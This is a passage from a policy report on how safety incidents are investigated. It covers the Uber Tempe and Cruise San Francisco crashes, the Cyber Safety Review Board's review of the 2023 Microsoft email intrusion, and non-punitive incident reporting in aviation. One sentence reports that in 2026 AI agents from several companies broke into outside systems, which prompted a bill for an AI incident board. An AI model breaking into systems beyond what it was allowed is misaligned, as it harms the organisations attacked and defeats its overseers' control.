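| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency; withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans to slow gradually |

Anyone who watched Herzberg cross one lane would expect her to enter the next. But the software, which never classified her as a pedestrian, kept discarding the evidence of her movement, so it predicted that she would either stand still or travel along her lane like traffic.

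The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake immediately. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had built in a delay. The software waited one second if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity) or a very abrupt change in braking. In that second the hazard might disappear or the operator might act, although the software did not warn her that it was waiting. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

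Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking within this limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

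The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and estimated that its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

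Video from inside the car shows that the operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, including five of the six seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and that just before the crash she was using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Records that the police obtained from streaming services showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip.

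Investigators who visited the site at the same hour as the crash found visibility considerably better than in the footage the police had published within three days. The road looked almost black in that footage, and viewers could easily have concluded that no driver would have seen Herzberg in time. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

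### The safeguards that Uber removed

The NTSB also examined why the operator was so distracted. Research in aviation, shipping and industrial control has found that the less often a machine fails, the less carefully people monitor it, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

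Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, before the crash, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones while supervising a car. The company dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

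The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators encountered them regularly, but nobody had made sure that the software could account for jaywalking.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while under the influence of drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

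This order puts the most emphasis on one employee, although 11 of the 19 findings concern Uber's technology or management. Someone who read only the first sentence of the probable cause would misjudge what the NTSB thought needed to change, because the agency addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

### Who acted on the recommendations

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external review. NTSB investigators told the company about safety problems they found during the investigation. By December 2018, eleven months before the final report, Uber had made enough changes to resume testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

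Each car now carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Engineers had spent about nine months changing the radar frequency and programming the brakes to prioritise commands, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer waited before braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

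By the time of its final report, the NTSB had only one recommendation left for Uber, to finish introducing a safety management system. This is a company-wide method of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected to finish by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

Outside Uber, the results varied by state. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. Applying for a permit there was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported twenty months later, any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing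 crash risk and operator inattention, and have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage all states to do the same.

At the federal level, NHTSA had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them. The law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to answer NTSB recommendations, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. By the time of the Cruise crash, NHTSA still did not require the assessments, though in June 2021 it had ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

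### The criminal decisions after Tempe

Prosecutors considered Uber and the operator separately. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because its own prosecutors had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and returned the case to Maricopa. A grand jury there indicted the operator for negligent homicide in August 2020, nine months after the NTSB published its report. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

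The only person to receive a criminal sentence was an employee who had no say over the software, whether a second operator rode along, or whether anyone reviewed the camera footage. This does not show that the prosecutors were wrong, because they had to decide whether a particular person or company had committed a crime, while the NTSB had to work out how to prevent another crash. But the next operator investigators want to interview may notice that the NTSB's criticism of Uber did not protect its employee from prosecution.

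### The Cruise crash

In the San Francisco crash, a woman was crossing against the signal near Fifth and Market Streets at about 9.30 in the evening when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi, which had nobody inside, braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

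Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. The car therefore tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed put. The software briefly detected the woman's legs in one camera's footage but did not keep track of her. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to find out what had happened.

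By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. Cruise staff intended to show the officials the full video, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of the first written report it submitted under NHTSA's June 2021 order.

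The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the complete video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and federal recall rules required it to describe the fault in a public filing.

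### An investigation by the company's own lawyers

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages. Cruise published the firm's report in late January 2024, less than four months after the crash, with Exponent's technical analysis as an annex.

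The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on news coverage that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. Staff therefore stressed the Nissan's role and left out what their own car did next. The lawyers did not conclude, on the evidence then available, that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators.

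An inquiry of this type can have excellent access. Managers can instruct employees to attend interviews, and the company already holds their messages, which an outside agency might spend months trying to obtain. Without this access, the firm would have struggled to put together its account of who knew about the dragging, and when.

But the law firm's client is the company, which sets the scope, normally decides whether anyone else may read the report, and can often use legal privilege to keep the interview notes from outsiders. The lawyers must also protect the company's interests, and by January 2024 Cruise faced inquiries from the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Employees who speak to such lawyers have no assurance that the company won't dismiss them or pass their accounts to prosecutors. The NTSB kept company lawyers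 off its team at Tempe, but they led the investigation at Cruise.

The law firm's report described Cruise's conduct more mildly than the company itself later did. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the law firm's finding, made ten months earlier, was about what the evidence showed of Cruise employees' intentions.

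The firm's remit also excluded anyone outside the company, so it did not have to examine whether the DMV or NHTSA had supervised Cruise properly. The NTSB, by contrast, had criticised both NHTSA and Arizona in its report on the Tempe crash.

Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred prosecution for three years on condition that the company met the agreement's terms. Two regulators had already penalised Cruise. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, settled for $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September for incomplete crash reports.

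These sums come to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

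### What other developers could learn, and when

| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| First official technical account | Preliminary report after about two months | Recall filing after about five weeks |
| Full public account | After 20 months | After less than four months |
| Who wrote the full account | NTSB staff | A law firm and a consultancy that the company hired |
| Who received recommendations | Uber, NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state officials | Cruise |
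| Last criminal outcome | After five years and four months | After 13 months |

The NTSB's preliminary report already contained one of the most useful facts for other developers. According to *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's summary of the report, Uber's cars could not make emergency braking manoeuvres while the computer was driving. The final report changed the early figures only slightly. It revised the time of first detection from about 6 seconds before impact to 5.6, and the time when emergency braking was needed from 1.3 seconds before impact to 1.2.

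The final report also explained why the software could not predict Herzberg's path. Another developer could use this explanation to check whether its own software discarded an object's history in the same way. The lessons about Uber's management apply even more widely, since many companies rely on a person to supervise an automated system that rarely fails. But the NTSB's full explanation came twenty months after the crash, long after Uber had replaced that version of the software.

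Cruise's full account appeared much sooner, and Exponent's annex gave other developers a specific problem to look for in how a car behaves after a collision when someone may be underneath it. However, Cruise chose to publish when it had lost its permits and needed to regain regulators' trust. A firm under less pressure could have kept the same report private. The recall filing did not depend on the company's willingness to publish, and it was the fastest official explanation in either case. It covered the faulty software but not the company's conduct towards the regulators.

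### Whether the threat of punishment made people less candid

Uber faced possible criminal charges for the first year of the NTSB's investigation, but it gave investigators what they described as a comprehensive dataset, including the video that showed its employee looking away from the road. Uber had reasons to cooperate, since it wanted to resume testing and the NTSB could have subpoenaed it. The case suggests that a company may share its records while prosecutors are still deciding whether to charge it, at least when it has little to gain by refusing.

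The operator's account was wrong on important points. The evidence does not show whether she feared prosecution or dismissal, or misremembered. Her answers did little harm to the investigation because the camera, the tablet and the streaming records showed what she had been doing. If the car had recorded less, her answers might have done more harm.

The firm's account of an adversarial attitude towards regulators at Cruise gives some support to the view that enforcement discourages candour. Any of the 100 or more employees who knew about the dragging could have told an official, and some might have done so in a confidential interview with a safety investigator. But the firm attributed the silence mainly to Cruise's preoccupation with the press and poor coordination, and the possibility of penalties did not prevent that silence. Promising the company immunity might therefore have changed little.

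Enforcement powers helped expose the omission. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA and needed the DMV's permission to operate, so both agencies could demand answers. The DMV could also suspend the permits once it believed Cruise had misled it. The fines came about a year later and revealed much less.

Investigators could have discovered the omission without penalizing anyone if they had obtained the original records early. With the complete video on the first night, they would not have depended on an internet connection or on what Cruise's staff chose to mention. The NTSB can compel people to hand over such records, though it cannot fine anyone. The AI investigating body that some researchers have proposed would need the same power to obtain transcripts and logs.

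## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the Microsoft intrusion of 2023

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 to review major cyber incidents, after Russian hackers had entered government networks through SolarWinds software. The board could not subpoena a company's records, as the NTSB can, or count on managers to make staff available, as the lawyers Cruise hired could. Companies took part in its reviews voluntarily, and it could not punish them. Even so, in April 2024 it publicly judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the government dismissed all of the board's members.

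### Members and powers

The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed up to 20 standing members, appointed by the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. At least seven represented federal bodies, including the FBI, the Department of Justice and the National Security Agency. Others came from private companies, including suppliers of software and security products. A federal official chaired the board, and the deputy chair came from the private sector.

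The industry members kept their ordinary jobs and received no government pay. They served in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, filed financial disclosures and signed non-disclosure agreements. They also had to report possible conflicts of interest to a CISA employee assigned to the board. The charter gave assessing one's own employer or a competitor as an example, but it left the CISA employee to decide how to handle conflicts. The board had a budget of $3.2 million and seven full-time staff.

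The board had only advisory duties, but it was not fully separate from enforcement, because officials from the FBI and the Department of Justice sat on it. Under the charter, members generally had to keep information that companies submitted within the board, and they could not use their board work for other purposes. The charter allowed disclosure where the law or a professional duty required it. A company deciding what to hand over therefore had to consider that a senior Justice Department official would read it.

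A majority of the board had to approve each report, and dissenting members could attach their own reports. The DHS secretary then had to pass the board's report to the president unaltered. A public version could include a company's confidential information only if the company consented in writing.

### How the intruders reached the mailboxes

In May and June 2023 a hacking group broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

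When someone signs in to Microsoft's mail service, the company's identity system issues a *token*, which the mail service accepts in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so the group could forge tokens.

The key should no longer have worked, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company still changed the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still valid.

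Even a valid consumer key should not have given access to government email. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place, but it had not adequately updated the software that distinguished them, so the mail service accepted either type. This flaw let the intruders use the stolen key to enter essentially any Exchange Online account.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a detailed log of who had opened which mailbox. At the time, Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had bought. The Commerce Department did not have the licence, and Microsoft could not provide the missing records afterwards because it had never collected them.

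| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to the mailboxes |
| 15 and 16 June 2023 | The State Department notices unusual activity and alerts Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables the stolen key |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft discovers that the intruders have forged tokens with the key |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft announces the intrusion |
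| 11 August 2023 | The DHS secretary announces the board's review |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes an explanation of how the intruders probably got the key |
| November 2023 | Microsoft tells the board that this explanation was inaccurate |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects the explanation publicly |
| 2 April 2024 | DHS publishes the board's report |

According to the dates for late June, Microsoft disabled the key two days before it found out what the intruders were doing with it. This order is puzzling, and the board does not explain it.

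### The questions and the evidence

The DHS secretary asked the board to assess the intrusion and to review how cloud companies in general check their users' identities. He did not give it a detailed list of questions. The board examined how the intruders got in, how Microsoft and the government responded, what they told the victims and the public, and whether other cloud companies had better defences.

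The board gathered briefings and written material from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce Departments, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Microsoft's competitors Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. Many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized", so outsiders cannot tell who supplied some of the facts.

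These interviews showed how a poor early explanation can waste other investigators' time. Microsoft at first suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from users' devices. On that advice, British investigators spent two days collecting as many phones and other devices from victims as they could. Some victims also ignored Microsoft's warnings because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon received a notice telling him to change his password, but it looked so odd that he changed the password directly instead of using the link. He learned only later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account.

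### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft never established how the intruders obtained the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft. This work was still going on nine months after the intrusion came to light.

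On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation. A system that signed tokens had crashed in April 2021 and left a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. According to Microsoft, the dump contained the key, and staff moved it to a less protected network for debugging. The intruders could have reached it there through an engineer's account they had taken over in 2021. The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, and had connected to Microsoft's network with a device that was already compromised.

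Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left its public account unchanged, and told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged communications with its lawyers. Microsoft published the correction in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

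The board rightly treated this as important. Customers who believed the first account could assume that Microsoft had found and fixed the weakness, when nobody knew whether the thieves could still get in the same way.

A subpoena would probably not have explained the theft, because Microsoft did not have the logs that would show it. A subpoena also does not normally override legal privilege. But it might have let the board check whether Microsoft had withheld anything. Without one, the board could only write that it believed the company had answered its questions to the best of its ability.

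### The judgement on Microsoft's security culture

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have occurred. The 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing its keys, by hand or automatically. An alarm for tokens that Microsoft's own system had not produced would probably have exposed the forgeries without the State Department's help.

The board inferred from these errors that Microsoft's culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. Its best evidence was management's decisions to stop changing keys after the outage without prioritizing an automated way to change them, and to leave a public statement uncorrected for months when Microsoft knew it was wrong.

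The board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Where possible, it now records each token it issues in a database so that it can reject any it did not create. But the board learned about these protections mainly from briefings by the companies, and it does not describe any tests of its own.

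Two of the board's other reasons are weaker. One was a separate intrusion by Russian hackers, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. The board acknowledged that this intrusion was outside its review. The other was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect high standards but not evidence of how the company behaved.

The board worked from corporate briefings and written answers, unlike the lawyers who interviewed Cruise's employees. It could see what Microsoft had decided, but had less evidence of how engineers and managers had weighed security against other goals. Its conclusion about Microsoft's culture is therefore plausible but less certain than its account of the technical failures.

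### The recommendations and what changed

The board made 25 recommendations, only two of them to Microsoft alone.

| Addressee | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's chief executive and directors | Publish a plan for security reform with deadlines; consider putting security work ahead of new features |
| All cloud providers | Change keys often and automatically; provide security logs at no extra charge; correct false public statements promptly; report suspected attacks by foreign states |
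| Large companies | Check the companies they acquire for existing intrusions |
| Standards bodies | Revise identity standards to withstand attacks by states |
| CISA | Check every year which protections the main providers use, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer |
| FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use | Re-examine older approvals; hold special reviews after serious incidents |
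| NIST | Update its catalogue of security controls |

The board also recommended that providers keep logs of access to each signing key while it is in use and for at least two years afterwards, so that investigators of another theft would have the records that were missing in this one. None of the recommendations was binding, although some would have used the government's buying power to put pressure on the providers.

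Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its mail service by early July 2023, and had stopped reserving the detailed logs for buyers of the expensive licence by the time the report appeared. In November 2023 it began the company-wide Secure Future Initiative. In May 2024, after the report, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. In September the company announced that it now kept its signing keys in dedicated hardware and changed them automatically.

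These steps closely match what the board asked for. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, also praised Microsoft's efforts to improve its basic security. Joyce had taken part in the review for the NSA, so his praise comes from outside the company. It is hard to tell how much credit the board deserves, because the Secure Future Initiative began five months before the report, while the review was under way. Most of the evidence of progress comes from Microsoft itself.

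Unlike the NTSB, the board had no staff who tracked recommendations for years. A Lawfare article on reforming the board suggested that its support staff do this between incidents.

### Criticisms of the board and the replies

Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, objected to how the board chose its industry members. In MeriTalk's *Rep Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he argued that people might court CISA's director for a seat and then investigate their competitors. Neither Congress nor the public could see how members were selected or when they recused themselves, and a company might be reluctant to share its secrets with rivals. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler called for a formal way to recuse private-sector members, according to The Washington Times (2024).

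The Microsoft review partly answers this objection. Eight of the twelve members who took part were federal officials, and none of the other four worked for a rival cloud provider. Heather Adkins, a Google executive who had been the board's first deputy chair, did not take part. Dmitri Alperovitch took her place as deputy. He ran a policy institute but had earlier co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. The board did not explain who had stood aside or why, so readers could not judge whether it had handled conflicts of interest well.

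CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* defends the mixed membership as a way to combine government and private expertise and bring the resulting advice directly to the DHS secretary and the president. The board needed that expertise in this case to judge which protections were realistic for a cloud company. Some practitioners also thought the outcome was fair. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the report a "well-earned rebuke" and argued that the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

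The federal members had conflicts of interest too. CISA had helped respond to the intrusion, its director appointed the board, and one of its officials sat on the review. The board found that federal rules for cloud services did not consistently require sound handling of keys. But it made no recommendation about the government's heavy dependence on Microsoft, an issue that a team made up mostly of officials was not well placed to raise.

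Critics also questioned the board's choice of incidents. The executive order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it never reviewed that case. It first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and then studied the hacking group Lapsus$. Officials replied that others had already examined SolarWinds closely. The Lawfare article, whose authors say they share responsibility for the original rules, conceded that "significant cyber incident" was too vague a test and that they should have set clearer standards.

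The board took almost eight months to report on Microsoft, which is faster than the NTSB's target but much slower than the NRC's deadline for an incident investigation team. The delay in correcting Microsoft's public explanation was more damaging. The board knew in November 2023 that the explanation was wrong, but customers did not find out until the following March. The board's charter allowed it to send urgent interim reports only to the president, and it needed the company's consent to publish confidential information. It therefore kept asking Microsoft to correct the explanation, and Microsoft decided when to do so.

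### The dismissal in January 2025 and the bills of 2026

In late 2024 the board began to review intrusions into American telephone companies by Salt Typhoon, another hacking group linked to China. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting DHS secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. He cited the misuse of resources and the need to put national security first, and invited the former members to reapply. The Salt Typhoon review stopped before the board had published anything from it.

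The order covered every DHS advisory committee, so it is not evidence that the government was punishing the board for its findings, but it does show how little protection the board had. An executive order had created the board, and the board's charter let the DHS secretary end it at any time. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) stated that the board would also lapse unless the secretary renewed it every two years. The board had obtained detailed evidence from one of the world's most powerful software companies without legal compulsion and had published a blunt judgement on the company, but a single memorandum was enough to stop it from doing so again.

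The administration has not publicly restored the board, and in the autumn of 2026 members of Congress proposed two successors that would be established by law. Senator Ed Markey introduced the first, a Democratic bill, in September, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board with subpoena power and five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm for five-year terms. No more than three could come from one party. Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, it would not depend on voluntary cooperation or on CISA's director.

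Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the second bill on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, without enforcement powers, and set rules on conflicts of interest. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for selecting incidents and hold a majority vote before opening an investigation. These rules address the complaints about secrecy and vague criteria, but the board would still be part of an agency whose work it might need to examine. If either bill became law, a DHS secretary could no longer abolish the board by memorandum, although a president could still weaken it by leaving its seats empty.

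## Protecting witnesses and reporters from punishment: aviation and health care

Aviation and health authorities often protect people who report a mistake or answer an investigator's questions, on the theory that people will disclose more if they are less likely to be punished. These protections, which vary in strength, are meant to prevent problems like the Uber operator's inaccurate account of the Tempe crash. The theory is plausible, but most of the evidence for it consists of counts of reports, which can rise or fall for many reasons.

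### Immunity, limits on use and delay

In a hypothetical case, an air traffic controller clears two aircraft to fly towards each other at the same altitude. The pilots see each other in time and turn away. The controller reports her mistake.

*Immunity* would bar the aviation authority from punishing her for the mistake, even if it had other evidence. A *limit on use* would keep her report out of certain proceedings, but the authority could still punish her if radar recordings and the pilots' accounts proved the mistake. *Delay* would make the authority wait until the safety investigators had finished. It could then use any evidence it obtained, including her report.

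| Protection | What the controller still risks | What the authority gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Punishment only if an exception applies | The power to punish her, whatever the evidence |
| Limit on use | Punishment based on other evidence | Her report as evidence |
| Delay | Punishment based on any evidence, including her report | Time, and any evidence that disappears meanwhile |

Delay gives the controller little reason to be candid, because she knows that a prosecutor may eventually read what she wrote. It mainly helps the investigators, who get to the evidence first. It can also accidentally become immunity if the deadline for prosecution passes while the authority waits. The NRC's rule that keeps violations outside an incident team's scope gives a witness none of these protections, since enforcement staff may use the team's report.

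### From the American regulator to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing 92 people. According to a NASA briefing (2016), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the near miss but had no way to pass the United pilots' experience on to TWA and other airlines.

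The NTSB recommended a national system for reporting such incidents, and the FAA set one up in April 1975. The system was weak because pilots who reported their own mistakes were confessing to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. According to the aviation writer Martin, several earlier reporting systems had failed, and the FAA recognised that it needed an objective third party. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to regulate or punish pilots, to redesign the programme and receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating on 15 April 1976. NASA still runs it, largely with FAA money.

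Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She sends NASA a report, and NASA's staff remove her name and other identifying details before they analyse it. The FAA says that it may not seek information that would identify her, and that NASA may not release such information to the FAA.

The FAA may still discover the error from radar. It can then find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she filed her report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and she meets some further conditions. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, explains that the FAA does this because it considers filing a report a sign of a "constructive attitude" likely to prevent future violations.

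Removing the pilot's name therefore limits how her report can be used, and the waiver gives her partial immunity. But a pilot who deliberately broke the rule cannot claim the waiver, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that the system does not accept confidential reports of crimes or accidents. Excluding accidents loses little information because they usually come to light anyway and the NTSB can investigate them, so the system is most useful for mistakes that do not cause accidents.

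Removing names from reports is a strong form of confidentiality, because NASA cannot hand over a name it no longer holds. But it also means that nobody can ask a pilot follow-up questions or notice that she keeps making the same mistake.

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records that reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997. NASA had received more than 1.3 million by 2016. AOPA observes that pilots often file a report to obtain the waiver, but the growth does not measure the waiver's effect, because air traffic increased over the same period and more pilots learned that the system existed. The waiver may also skew the reports towards mistakes that pilots expect the FAA to notice.

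### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Danish pilots and controllers lost confidentiality and later regained it in a stronger form. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of the reports it had received. Airlines and other operators complained, and Danish accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

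In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report incidents. A parliamentary committee then asked the association to set out its case, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the new system, which required people to report incidents, prohibited the authorities from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecution of people on the basis of their own reports.

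SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how incident reporting worked in Danish air traffic control, drawing on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who led incident investigations at Naviair, the country's air traffic control company. A controller had 72 hours to report an incident. The supervisor on duty put the report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators could open. The investigators generally still worked as controllers, which made them more credible to the people they interviewed. They could give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence.

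The law gave no protection for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair could also retrain a controller or withdraw her certification, if it did so for safety and not as a punishment. A controller who lost her job this way might still see it as punishment.

The two accounts describe the central protection differently. According to Denmark's paper, the authorities could not use a report to prosecute the person who wrote it. SKYbrary describes immunity from any penalty related to the incident. In its example, a pilot reports a controller's mistake, and the pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as she reports the mistake too. If SKYbrary is right, the law did more than limit the use of her own report, because it protected her even when someone else had supplied the evidence.

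| Reports counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports to the regulator, around the forced disclosure of 1997 | Level of 1996 | Half that level in 1998 |
| Reports on flight operations, around the 2001 law | Level under the old voluntary system | More than 75% higher |
| Reports from air traffic controllers, around the 2001 law | 15 in a year | 980 in the following year |
| Reports of lost separation (aircraft too close together), around the 2001 law | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in the following year |

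The controllers' figures come from *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international group of airlines, regulators and unions. The guide dates the law to 2002, so it is unclear which twelve months the figures cover.

Reports of lost separation roughly tripled, which is a fairer comparison than the rise in total reports from 15 to 980. The figures suggest that most or all of the 15 earlier reports concerned lost separation, while the new rules also required controllers to report many other events, including runway incursions, departures from procedure and equipment failures. Reporting stayed high afterwards. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and still averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

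Even the threefold rise in reports does not show how much protection increased reporting, because Denmark had also made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, and Naviair had briefed its controllers extensively. The fall between 1996 and 1998 is better evidence in one respect, because the known change was the loss of confidentiality. But it compares only two years, and people may have feared press coverage more than prosecution.

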